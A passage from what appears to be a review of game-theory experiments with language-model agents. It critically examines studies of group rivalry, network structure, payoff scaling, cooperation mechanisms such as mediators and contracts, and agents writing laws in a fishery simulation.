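| | Repeated interaction | Group competition | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | None | Two of three | Two of three |
| Goal in the prompt | Highest personal score | Highest group score | Highest group and personal score |
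| Matches between teammates | No teams | 0 | 6 |
| Total matches | 15 | 9 | 15 |
| Qwen3 14B | 22%, opening 27% | 23%, opening 26% | 32%, opening 39% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21%, opening 29% | 13%, opening 29% | 43%, opening 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50%, opening 61% | 59%, opening 71% | 55%, opening 65% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the combined condition, as the hypothesis predicts, while Cogito cooperated most under group competition alone. Cogito did worse on questions about its opponents' behaviour, so Tonini and Galke suggest that it understood the game less well. The goal in its instructions may also have influenced it less.

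### Did rivalry raise cooperation, or did the instructions?

The goal in the prompt could explain much of the result even if rivalry had no effect. Under the prompt's payoffs, two teammates together earn 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect. A player who wants the highest group score should therefore cooperate with a teammate whatever the teammate does. Against a rival, only the player's own points count towards the group score, so defecting earns more in any single round.

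An agent that followed the group goal literally and considered only the current round would cooperate in all 6 matches with teammates and none of the 9 with rivals. If all matches lasted equally long, it would cooperate 40% of the time in the combined condition and 0% under group competition. Phi-4's rates were 43% and 13%. Tonini and Galke report that the higher cooperation in the combined condition came mainly from matches between teammates, which fits the idea that Phi-4 followed the goal literally as well as it fits their own explanation.

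Leaving out the matches between teammates also makes the overall rates hard to compare. If Phi-4 cooperated with rivals 13% of the time in both conditions, it would need to cooperate with teammates 88% of the time to reach 43% overall. Adding the six matches between teammates could therefore produce the whole increase without any change in behaviour towards rivals. In the simulations by Efferson and colleagues, the group-competition scenario includes games within groups, and all its games are one-shot. The language-model version has no games within groups in that condition, and its matches are still repeated.

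The opening moves seem to offer better evidence, because the prompt hides the opponent's name and team until the second round. But an agent in the combined condition could work out that two of its five possible opponents are teammates. Cooperating gains the group 1 point if a teammate cooperates and 3 if a teammate defects. It costs the group 2 points if a rival cooperates and 1 if a rival defects. If q is the chance that an unknown opponent cooperates, the average gain from cooperating is

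0.4 × [1q + 3(1 − q)] − 0.6 × [2q + 1(1 − q)] = 0.6 − 1.4q

This is positive when q is below about 43%, so even a player who cares only about the current round's group score has a reason to cooperate with a stranger. Under group competition, every opponent is a rival, so this reason disappears. Tonini and Galke call the measure "one-shot cooperation", but the match can continue after the opening move, so a player may also cooperate to encourage the opponent to cooperate later.

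The published intervals are probably too narrow. For Phi-4 in the combined condition, the 95% interval for opening cooperation is 35% to 51%. That is about the width expected from 150 independent moves, but the moves came from only five tournaments, in which agents carried their plans and memories from match to match.

The payoffs are also unclear. In the paper's table, a lone cooperator gets −1 and players get 0 each for mutual defection, but in the quoted prompt these payoffs are 0 and 1. The project page, *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), repeats the table. However, a sample match history in the paper awards a lone cooperator 0, which suggests that the agents played with the prompt's payoffs. Both versions are prisoner's dilemmas in which the group goal favours cooperating with teammates. Cooperation can be an equilibrium when the chance of another round is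 at least 0.4 with the table's payoffs, or at least 0.5 with the prompt's. Anyone reusing the public code should check the payoff settings before comparing results.

Experiments with people show how to separate these influences. In *Unity Through Rivalry*, Stringhi, Albertazzi and Gil-Gallen had pairs play a repeated prisoner's dilemma either alone or in a tournament against another pair, with no money for winning. Pairs cooperated more in the tournament. Böhm and Rockenbach (2013) made a smaller change in *The Inter-Group Comparison*. Some groups in a public goods game saw only their own contributions, while others also saw those of an unconnected group, and this comparison alone increased cooperation. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* also found a large increase, but the competition aligned individual and group interests, so the result does not isolate the feeling of rivalry.

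In a similar test with language models, every tournament would keep all 15 matches and the goal of the highest personal score, and half of the tournaments would add team names and team totals. The researcher would report cooperation with teammates separately from cooperation with rivals. A further condition could change only the goal.

### NetworkGames

Qiu (2025), in *NetworkGames*, introduces an open-source framework in which language models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a network. One part of the framework holds the network and another assigns each agent one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. Each round has three phases:

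1. The code calculates what share of each agent's neighbours cooperated in the previous round.
2. Each agent chooses a move for every neighbour separately. Its prompt contains its personality, the payoffs, its history with that neighbour, the neighbour's personality type and the summary from the first phase.
3. The code awards points and updates the histories.

The main experiments had 50 agents running on Llama 3.2 3B, a small 2024 model. Qiu compared three types of network. In the regular network, every agent has four neighbours. A small-world network starts as a ring in which each agent is linked to its four nearest neighbours, and then some links are moved to random agents. A scale-free network grows by adding agents that are more likely to link to those that already have many links, which produces a few hubs with many links.

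The table shows the percentage of links on which both agents cooperated, averaged over 20 rounds, for three random seeds. The last column gives the clustering coefficient, which measures how often two neighbours of the same agent are also neighbours of each other.

| Network | Seed 42 | Seed 100 | Seed 2026 | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 47.8% | 64.6% | 52.1% | 0.090 |
| Small-world, 10% chance of moving a link | 45.6% | 62.7% | 51.0% | 0.343 |
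| Small-world, 50% chance | 36.7% | 58.1% | 47.8% | 0.138 |
| Scale-free | 42.0% | 54.5% | 45.5% | 0.261 |

The seed, which determines the links and where each personality sits, mattered more than the type of network. Cooperation in the regular network varied by 17 percentage points between seeds, while the best and worst networks for a given seed never differed by more than 11 points. Still, the first three networks kept the same order for every seed, in larger networks of 100 and 300 agents, and with two other small models. The direction of the effect therefore looks fairly reliable for these models, although the differences were sometimes tiny. With Gemma 3, cooperation ranged from 14.3% in the regular network to 13.2% in the more random small-world network.

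Qiu's explanation is less convincing. He argues that tightly clustered neighbourhoods protect cooperators in the regular network and that long-distance links let defection spread, but the regular network has the lowest clustering of the four. A ring that links each agent to its four nearest neighbours would have a clustering coefficient of 0.5 and an average distance of 6.6 links between agents, while Qiu reports 0.090 and 3.0. His "regular" network seems to link each agent to four others chosen at random. Its distinctive feature may be that every agent has the same number of neighbours, but Qiu did not design the experiment to test the effect of this.

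The effect of hubs was larger. Qiu gave the five best-connected agents in a scale-free network either a sociable, caring personality or a commanding, goal-driven one. Mutual cooperation was 67.5% with the caring hubs, 28.0% with the commanding hubs and 43.8% with random personalities. The order was the same for the other two seeds. Part of this effect is arithmetic, because a hub that defects rules out mutual cooperation on all of its many links. Measuring cooperation only on links between non-hub agents would show whether the hubs changed anyone else's behaviour.

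Removing the summary of neighbours' behaviour from the prompt cut cooperation from about 45% to 25%. In separate games between pairs, removing the match history made almost no difference. The network may therefore have influenced agents mainly through one line of text about what most neighbours did. The code takes the first "COOPERATE" or "DEFECT" in a reply as the move, so it could misread an agent that considers one option before choosing the other.

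### From two players to three in FAIRGAME

FAIRGAME, the framework that builds experiments from a configuration file and a prompt template, originally handled only two-player payoff tables. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, extended it to a three-player public goods game. They had to change three parts:

- A formula replaced the payoff table, because payoffs now depend on the total number of contributors.
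- The history now stores the actions and payoffs of the whole group in each round.
- New prompt templates explain the group's incentives and include examples calculated from the settings.

The new pseudocode also collects everyone's choices before it updates the history, which avoids the ordering problem in the original version.

In each round, a player either contributes 10 points or keeps them, and its payoff is its share of the multiplied pool minus its contribution. The number of players is a setting in this formula, so running a larger single group should take little work. Adding teams or links between groups would require a different payoff formula and new prompts.

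Huynh and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, all since replaced by stronger models, in 10-round games in English and Vietnamese with multipliers of 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9. A player who contributes loses a net 6.3 points at the lowest multiplier but only 0.3 at the highest, and the models contributed more as the multiplier rose. Contributions started at roughly 40–60% and fell over time, usually faster in Vietnamese. Agents told to be selfish contributed at most about 2% of the time. The number of runs is uncertain because the table of settings lists 10 per condition, while the results mention 8 for Claude, 10 for Mistral and 6 for GPT.

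A framework that accepts larger groups can also vary who is in them. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) uses three types of agent in a four-player game. It tests 10 of the 15 possible combinations: three groups with only one type, one group split evenly between two types, and six groups with three agents of one type and one of another. The last six help test whether one free-rider can undermine a cooperative group, or one cooperator can improve an uncooperative one.

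### Games that link two groups

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, ran six games with 41 open models of up to 70 billion parameters. The standard set-up had two groups of five agents, and the researchers simulated each game 50 times per model. One of the games is the weakest-link game, in which each player chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and receives

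payoff = 2 × lowest effort among all ten players − own effort

If everyone chooses 10, everyone earns 10 points. If one player chooses 2 instead, that player earns 2 and the other nine lose 6 each, including all five members of the other group. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, nobody gains by slacking when the others choose 10, because choosing 9 would earn only 9. Players still need to trust each other, because any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it.

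The models came close to the best joint outcome 64% of the time in the weakest-link game, compared with 2.4% in a public goods game and 0.5% in a common-pool resource game, both of which reward free-riding. A low score in one game is therefore weak evidence that a model is uncooperative in general. Larger models came slightly closer to the best outcome overall. Varying group size from 3 to 10 members had no clear effect, though not every game used every size.

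The weakest-link formula treats the ten players as one large group, so the division into two groups exists only in the prompts and in any discussion within groups. The same is true of the basic resource game, in which all ten players draw on one pool. In a variant of that game, players can pay to punish members of their own group but not members of the other.

Membership matters more in the O-ring game, named after the part whose failure destroyed the Challenger space shuttle. Each player withdraws 0 to 10 units from a shared pool of 200, at a cost of one point per unit, and uses them to improve the quality of its own work. A group's output is

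output = 1,000 × share of the pool remaining × product of its members' qualities

where quality is a player's withdrawal divided by 10. If both groups produce at least 50, every player receives 20 points. If everyone withdraws 6 units, each group produces 54 and everyone earns 14 points. If one player withdraws only 5, its group produces 46, nobody receives the reward, and the other nine players lose 6 points each. Withdrawing 10 units each also succeeds but wastes points. The study's main measure for this game, the average withdrawal, is thus a poor measure of cooperation, since both high and low values can be bad for the group.

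The public goods game lets players keep their tokens, give them to their own group or give them to everyone:

| Use of one token | Return to the player | Total return to all players |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 1 | 1 |
| Own group's pool, multiplied by 2 and split among 5 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Global pool, multiplied by 1.5 and split among 10 | 0.15 | 1.5 |

In Kumar and colleagues' game, a token put in the group pool returns more than one put in the global pool, both to the contributor and in total. The game therefore doesn't test whether agents will put everyone's interests above their own group's, although Kumar and colleagues describe the global pool as rewarding universal cooperation. A global multiplier of 3 would make it test this, because a token in the global pool would then return 0.3 to the contributor and 3 in total.

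Some of the printed prompts also give the wrong group size. One version of the weakest-link prompt mentions 7 other participants instead of 9, and one public goods prompt lists 8 members in a player's group instead of 5. An agent using the second figure would have calculated a return of 0.25 per token from the group pool, not 0.4. A framework can prevent such errors by filling in every group size from one setting. All the games also have two groups, so a researcher would need to run the same payoffs with ten agents and no groups to measure the effect of dividing the players.

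### Why do agents favour their own group?

Agents that treat teammates better may be responding to the team's name, its members' past behaviour, or both. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) separates these influences. Eight agents belong to two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divides 10 points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. It then makes separate test decisions, with the group names and the history either present or absent. Favouritism is the points given to the agent's own group minus those given to the other group, so it ranges from −10 to 10.

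Chen tested 15 OpenAI models and repeated the main experiments with three Claude models, including Claude Opus 5.5. When agents could not keep any points, group names alone produced 6.2 points of favouritism in GPT-4.1 mini, and the history added only 0.4. When agents could keep points, the effect of the names fell to 1.8 and the history added 3.8. The effect of the names fell in the same way for all 12 OpenAI models that had shown a large one. Experiments in which agents give up nothing by being generous may therefore greatly exaggerate the effect of a group label.

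Chen also replaced the real history with four scripted ones. In the first, each group favours itself. In the second, everyone divides points equally. In the third, the agent's own group favours the other group. In the fourth, each group still favours itself, but the teammate in the test has been stingy to the agent and the outsider has been generous.

| Model | Groups favour themselves | Equal division | Own group favours the other | Stingy teammate, generous outsider |
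|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

Chen concludes that agents copy the behaviour they have seen in their group and have no fixed preference for its members. GPT-6 Astra, for example, divided points equally in 590 of 592 replies after real interaction, apparently because it had started by dividing equally and so never saw any favouritism. But it favoured its own group once a script showed others doing so.

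Copying is probably only part of the explanation. When groups favour themselves, an agent also receives more from its own group, so repaying generosity would produce a similar pattern. The last column shows that most of the stronger models do repay individuals, even when this goes against the group's usual behaviour. However, agents also extended their favouritism to newcomers who had a group label but had never given them anything, which repaying individuals cannot explain.

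The prompt's wording also matters, as a plain-prose version removed the effect of history for GPT-4.1 mini. Chen makes the strong version of the claim only for the nine stronger OpenAI models. For team tournaments, the findings suggest recording how teammates behave in the first few rounds, since early habits may matter more than the team's name.

### Changing membership and groups that act as one

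Most of these designs fix membership at the start. Tonini and Galke's players can leave a match but not their team. Chen, however, let agents change groups. Out of 2,304 offers to switch for free, agents on eight of the 15 models accepted none, and agents on six others accepted at most 10%. When the richest other group invited them, 93% of GPT-4o agents accepted, but at most 3% of agents did on six mostly newer models. When two members of an agent's group mistreated it, at least 92% of agents on 14 models paid 3 of their 10 points to leave.

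These are choices at a single moment, not a simulation of groups that grow and shrink. After the free offer, Chen gave every agent scripted futures in which it stayed or moved, regardless of its choice. Evolutionary models already include continuing movement. In the simulations by Efferson and colleagues, 8 or 16 of each group's 24 members migrate every generation, but the rate is fixed and the members don't choose to move. A framework that lets agents choose whether to move would have to update the membership list, decide whether agents keep their points when they move, and control what newcomers know about their new group. It would also have to account for how group size changes incentives. In a public goods game with a multiplier of 2, for example, adding a fifth member lowers each member's return on a contributed token from 0.5 to 0.4.

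Support for groups that choose a single action together is even less developed. Agents in Kumar and colleagues' games can discuss a plan with their group, but each then decides alone. Concordia entities can represent whole organisations, but the researcher's choice of decision rule can change the result even if no member changes its mind. For example, if three members each independently favour cooperation with a probability of 40%, the group cooperates 35% of the time under majority rule, 6% if cooperation requires unanimity, and 78% if one supporter is enough. An experiment that compares groups with individuals should therefore record each member's preference as well as the group's action.

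## How can payoffs and rules be varied?

With the players and groups fixed, a researcher can still change the game itself. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number changes only the units. Changing the payoffs' relative sizes creates a different game. Adding a mechanism, meaning a rule that makes cooperation worthwhile, keeps the payoff table but builds a larger game around it. In the prisoner's dilemma, these changes have the following effects, where δ is again the chance of another round:

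| Change | T, R, P, S | Effect on incentives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 3, 1, 0 | Mutual defection is the only equilibrium; repeated cooperation needs δ of at least 0.5 |
| Multiply every payoff by 10 | 50, 30, 10, 0 | None |
| Raise the reward for mutual cooperation to 4 | 5, 4, 1, 0 | Still a dilemma, but repeated cooperation needs δ of only 0.25 |
| Raise that reward to 6 | 5, 6, 1, 0 | No longer a dilemma, because mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium |
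| Make a defector pay the other player 3 points | 2, 3, 1, 3 | Cooperating always earns more |

A player prefers whichever of two actions earns more on average. Multiplying both averages by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so all best replies and equilibria stay the same. In the repeated game, the multiplier cancels out of the threshold (T − R)/(T − P).

Agents may still respond to the units. In the earlier example of the copying rule, with β = 1, a cooperator 1.8 points behind a defector switched strategy with probability 0.86. Dividing all payoffs by ten shrinks the gap to 0.18 points and lowers the probability to 0.54, which is close to chance. If all payoffs are instead multiplied by ten, the cooperator almost always switches. Multiplying the payoffs has the same effect as multiplying β, so a study that reports only one of them is hard to reproduce.

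Changes in the relative size of payoffs should affect behaviour, as they did in the earlier FAIRGAME studies. A change of units is a cleaner test of whether a model is responding to incentives or to the particular numbers used, because it should not change behaviour.

### Ten thousand games with the same incentives

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied the conventional penalties from the first FAIRGAME study (0, 2, 6 and 10, where lower is better) by ten numbers from 0.01 to 1,000. Five models played against copies of themselves in five languages, with four pairings of "cooperative" and "selfish" personalities and ten repeats of each combination. They collected 10,000 games of ten rounds each in August and September 2026. The whole study cost less than $160.

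Han and colleagues also added a check to FAIRGAME that blocks the results table unless every combination has the right number of games and the recorded penalties match the intended multiplier. This catches missing or mislabelled runs, which are easy to overlook in a grid this large.

Every model's cooperation rate changed with the units. The last two columns show how many percentage points more a model cooperated when the prompt called it cooperative rather than selfish.

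| Model | Lowest cooperation (multiplier) | Highest cooperation (multiplier) | Personality effect, multipliers up to 0.1 | Personality effect, larger multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% (0.25) | 45% (1) | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% (0.01) | 68% (5) | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% (1,000) | 87% (0.25) | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% (100) | 49% (0.1) | −91 | −68 |
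| Grok 4.20 | 27% (0.01) | 91% (2) | −44 | −30 |

The highest of ten rates will always exceed the lowest, even if the units have no effect. Han and colleagues therefore shuffled the multiplier labels among the games and recalculated the gap. Shuffling very rarely produced gaps as large as the real ones (p = 0.0025 for Claude and 0.0005 for the other models).

The size of the numbers cannot be the whole explanation, since Grok cooperated 82% of the time at a multiplier of 0.25, 63% at 0.5 and 81% at 1. At 0.5 the penalties are 0, 1, 3 and 5, the conventional textbook payoffs, so Grok may have associated them with the usual version of the game, in which higher numbers are better. But its cooperation also dropped at a multiplier of 100, where the numbers are unfamiliar. In a small check with Gemini, adding a decimal place changed cooperation by only about one percentage point, so the formatting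 is probably not responsible either.

Averaging the five models hides much of the effect because they moved in different directions. Their average varied by 15 percentage points across the multipliers, less than three of the models did individually. Language also mattered, with Grok's cooperation ranging from 14% to 100% in English and Qwen's varying by only 8 points in French. Comparisons between languages are less reliable than comparisons within one, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts describe penalties but tell the player to maximise a reward.

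With the smallest penalties, all five models cooperated more when the personality prompt called them selfish. The prompt describes a criminal interrogation, where "cooperative" could mean helping the police. Han and colleagues suggest this explanation for Qwen and Grok, which cooperated more when called selfish at every penalty scale. It does not explain why Claude and Gemini did so only at the smallest penalties.

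These results show that a cooperation rate measured with one set of penalties may not hold for another. A framework can make this easy to check by treating the multiplier as an ordinary setting, and researchers should report results separately for each model. The results do not show that the models were irrational, because the theory predicts no change only if a player cares only about the penalties. The story and the personality stay the same when the multiplier changes, so a player who takes the interrogation seriously might ignore a penalty of 0.02.

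### CoopEval's games and mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues built CoopEval to compare five mechanisms across four dilemmas. It also includes a condition that leaves each dilemma unchanged. The last column below applies the threshold formula to the player with the most to gain from defecting.

| Game | Each player's payoff if all cooperate | If all defect | Most a lone defector can earn | Lowest δ that supports cooperation |
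|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Public goods game, three players | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 5 | 2 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Trust game | 10 | 4 | 20 | 0.63 |

In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns that price minus 2. If one seller names 5, the other earns 6 by naming 4 but only 5 by matching. The same reasoning at each lower price leads both sellers to name 2.

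In the trust game, the first player has already invested $1 in the second player's business and decides whether to add $4. The business quadruples the money, and the second player decides, without seeing the first player's choice, whether to share the returns. The second player always earns more by keeping everything. The first player would want to invest if the second were going to share, so only the second player is directly tempted to defect.

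A mechanism in CoopEval must leave the original actions available, create no extra points, and be able to support cooperation among selfish players. Non-binding conversation fails the last requirement because defecting still earns more, whatever the players have said.

#### Repetition and reputation

With repetition, the same players meet in every round. The prompt states an 80% chance of another round and shows the last three rounds. Ending games at random would make some much longer than others, so the code always runs 15 rounds and weights each by its chance of being reached: 1 for the first, 0.8 for the second, 0.64 for the third and so on. Rounds after the fifteenth would carry only about 3.5% of the total weight.

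With reputation, players change partners at random every round and see what each new partner did recently. The simple version shows only the partner's own past games, while the higher-order version also shows the histories of the partner's past opponents. This can matter because the simple version doesn't distinguish an agent that defected against a known cheat from one that defected against a cooperator.

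#### Mediators and contracts

A mediator is a third party that acts for any player who delegates to it. Its plan is public and specifies one action for each possible number of delegating players. A good plan for the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate if both delegate and defect if only one does. The row player then earns:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
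| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Delegate** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating never earns less than either of the original actions, and it earns more when the other player delegates too. A careless plan for the mediator can remove this advantage. In one of the sample prompts, the mediator cooperates no matter how many players delegate, so delegating is no safer than cooperating.

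A contract attaches a payment to each action, which the player either makes to the other players or receives from them, so the total payoff stays the same. If a defector in this prisoner's dilemma must pay the other player 2 points, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does.

The agents design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposes one and votes for every proposal it approves of, and the code picks the proposal with the most votes, breaking ties at random. A contract takes effect only if every player then signs it. Each stage needs its own prompt, so a game with these mechanisms requires more model calls than one in which agents only choose a move.

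### Why cooperation is possible under every mechanism

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all four families of mechanism. It applies to any game that has an equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers to it. Mediation and contracts let selfish players earn the payoffs of the better outcome in equilibrium, as do repetition and higher-order reputation if another round is likely enough. The equilibrium is subgame perfect, which means that no player could gain by changing strategy at any point in the game, even after someone has deviated. This rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out. For simple reputation, Tewolde and colleagues prove only the weaker claim that cooperation is possible in a Nash equilibrium.

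The proof for repetition uses the punishment strategy described earlier, in which players cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. With an 80% chance of another round, always cooperating in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma earns an average of 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 points. Defecting at once earns 3 points and then 1 in each later round, for an average total of 7. A good mediator applies the same kind of punishment immediately, by defecting on behalf of a player when no one else delegates.

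The theorem shows that cooperation can be stable, but it doesn't guarantee that players will reach it. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. The players in the experiments also saw only the last three rounds, and for a limited history the proof again gives only a Nash equilibrium. Only experiments can therefore show which equilibrium language models reach.

### What six language-model agents did

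The agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, all of which stronger models have since overtaken. They made more than 50,000 decisions. The prompts told them to maximise their own points, and labelled the actions "A0", "A1" and so on to make the games harder to recognise. This did not always work. In one printed reply, Gemini identified "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma". Because language models are poor at choosing randomly, agents gave a probability for each action and the code used these probabilities to pick one at random.

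To combine results across the games, Tewolde and colleagues rescaled payoffs so that players earn 0 if all defect and 1 if all cooperate. The overall figures below are theirs, and the figures for single games are their published averages, rescaled the same way. "After selection" means after 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Overall | After selection |
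|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Simple reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Higher-order reputation | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

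Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Every mechanism raised the overall score, but their ranking depended on the game. Repetition did best in the trust game. Contracts scored higher than mediation overall almost entirely because of the public goods game, and the two did equally well in the prisoner's dilemma.

Reputation promoted cooperation much less than repetition did. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, most models defected at high rates in the first round, before anyone had a reputation. Agents then defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. Extra information seemed to reduce cooperation, but the higher-order histories were long nested lists, so the problem may have been the presentation rather than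 the information. A clear label such as "in good standing" might work better, but CoopEval did not test one.

Contracts raised the total payoff, but players' shares were uneven. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than it would have earned if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues attribute Claude's losses under contracts to occasional excessive generosity. A researcher who cares about fairness would need to report each player's payoff as well as the average.

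#### Why selection brings the scores close to 1

The scores rose during the selection steps because the mix of agents changed, not because any model learned. Under mediation, GPT-4o scored 0.24, largely because it often failed to delegate, sometimes choosing at random to "stay unpredictable". Claude and both versions of Gemini scored about 0.86. As agents that delegate become more common, they meet one another more often, which further raises the payoff from delegating. Repetition similarly favours agents that cooperate with other cooperators, and contracts favour those that propose and accept good terms. Without a mechanism, selection removes the agents that others can exploit, so the average score falls.

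The change is especially large in the public goods game, where the score rose from 0.33 to 0.99 under repetition, because one uncooperative player can spoil a group of three. If four of the six agents cooperate reliably with one another and the other two do not, a random pair contains only reliable agents 44% of the time, but a random group of three only 30%. Both figures rise to 100% once the unreliable agents disappear.

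Tewolde and colleagues did not run selection for the reputation mechanisms. The calculation needs a table of what each agent earns against each combination of opponents, and under these mechanisms agents change partners every round, so their scores do not fit into such a table.

#### What three repeats can support

The code ran each combination of game, mechanism and agents only three times. If a pair cooperated in two of its three runs, the 95% interval for its true rate of cooperation would be about 9% to 99%. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that results for single combinations may not be statistically significant, and they base their conclusions on averages over many combinations. The large average gap between having no mechanism and having a mediator or contract is convincing because it appears in all four games.

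Smaller comparisons are much less certain. In an extra test with the prisoner's dilemma and higher-order reputation, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.89 points when players saw two rounds of history, 1.09 with three and 1.80 with four. There is no obvious reason for the drop at three rounds, so much of the variation is probably noise. Noise may also explain the finding that reputation worked better when another round was less likely, which is the opposite of what theory predicts.

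Selection can magnify this noise. An agent that was lucky in its three runs looks successful, gains a larger share of the population, and then contributes the same lucky results to the final average. Rerunning the games among the surviving agents would show whether the scores stay near 1.

### When agents write the laws

Agents in CoopEval can design a mechanism, but only within a narrow format. Designing a mediator for the prisoner's dilemma means choosing one of two actions in each of two cases, so only four mediators are possible. GovSim-SelfGovern, the framework in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), gives agents far more freedom. It extends GovSim, a simulation of a shared fishery, by letting players write laws as computer code.

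Five agents fish in one lake for up to 12 rounds. The fish left after each harvest double in number, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs 7 units a round, and one that runs out of both fish and savings leaves the game for good. With a capacity of 100, the lake can supply 50 units a round, more than the 35 the group needs. In a harder version, capacity falls to 65 and the lake can eventually supply only 32.5. In the harshest version, capacity falls to 56, and the supply of 28 units is enough for only four agents.

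After each harvest, agents discuss what to do and may propose laws as short Python functions. A law can change catch limits, penalties, savings, a shared treasury or who belongs to the group. Before the vote, the code tests each law on a copy of the game. It rejects laws that create money or touch anything off limits, and returns an error message so the author can try again. Voters see a summary of each valid law and a preview of its effects. If a majority approves, the law runs every round from then on.

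Rehm tested eight models from four companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, with five runs of each per condition. A run succeeded if it lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved. In the rich lake, the power to make laws raised the success rate from 52.5% to 75%. This is only moderate evidence of a benefit, because the p-value rises from 0.035 to 0.21 after correction for the study's six comparisons. In the harder version the success rate was 5% with or without laws, and in the harshest it was 2.5% with laws and 0% without.

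The agents proposed ways to reduce the group's needs but voted against them. Across all three lakes, 17% of proposals were laws whose preview named a member to be expelled, and only 1.6% of these laws passed, compared with 35% of catch limits.

Rehm then changed the conditions in the harshest lake. Giving the group a treasury of 100 units raised the success rate to 27.5%, and so did turning on extended reasoning. Ten of the eleven groups that succeeded with the treasury kept all five members, whereas all eleven that succeeded with extended reasoning did so by shrinking the group. These still count as successes because the measure treats starvation as a failure but not expulsion. Letting a single agent pass laws without a vote raised the rate only to 15%.

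#### Replaying a law with one detail changed

Writing laws as code lets a researcher replay one with a single detail changed. Rehm took a law from an earlier run and changed when it would expel someone. Only 8% of voters approved when the expulsion was immediate and the preview named the victim, compared with 55% when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis and the preview therefore showed no victim. Showing the full code instead of a summary lowered approval of both versions but did not eliminate the difference. Most voters who saw the delayed version mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so they had noticed it.

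Rehm concludes that the form of a choice matters more than the agents' ethical beliefs. The evidence for this is mixed, because a law that expels someone only in a future crisis differs from one that expels someone today, and a voter could reasonably prefer it. A further test held the delay constant and added a line naming the future victim. Approval fell from 55% to 33%, so naming the victim has its own effect.

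The wording of the prompt had an even larger effect. In the harshest conditions, 34% of agents voted for a law that would expel them. The share rose to 91% when the prompt included an added sentence about duty to the community, and fell to 2.5% when it included one about self-interest. The laws that agents choose therefore depend partly on how the framework describes the choice.

### Comparable games or changeable rules

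A fixed grid like CoopEval's gives every agent the same games. A researcher can check in advance that cooperation is possible in each one, so a low score means the agents failed to cooperate. However, the agents can use only the institutions the researcher thought of. In CoopEval, for example, they could not set up a shared treasury or make a contract that changes from round to round.

When agents can rewrite the rules, two groups that start with the same lake may be playing different games by the third round. Their catches are then hard to compare, since one group may have fished less out of restraint and the other because of a legal limit. There is also no theorem for determining whether a given set of laws makes cooperation stable, and a Python law that depends on the state of the lake usually takes many simulated rounds to evaluate. Tewolde and colleagues could test CoopEval's contracts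 directly, and found that 94% of those proposed for the public goods game would make contributing at least as good as not contributing, whatever the others did.

Even Rehm's agents, which could expel a member or tax a catch, could not change the voting system or the way fish breed. Each additional power makes more institutions possible and adds ways for runs to diverge.

Researchers can make groups somewhat easier to compare by saving the laws that agents write and imposing them on new groups. In Rehm's study, all seven groups that first expelled a member in the opening three rounds succeeded, compared with one of the six that first did so in round 6 or later. Expelling someone early may have helped those seven groups succeed, or they may have been better organised from the start. Imposing the same expulsion law on new groups at a randomly chosen round would separate these explanations.

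## How can information and communication be varied?

Fewer of Rehm's agents approved a delayed expulsion when the preview named the future victim, although the law was the same. In any game, a researcher can change what players know and leave the actions and payoffs alone. The main settings are:

| Setting | Less information | More information | What the extra information makes possible |
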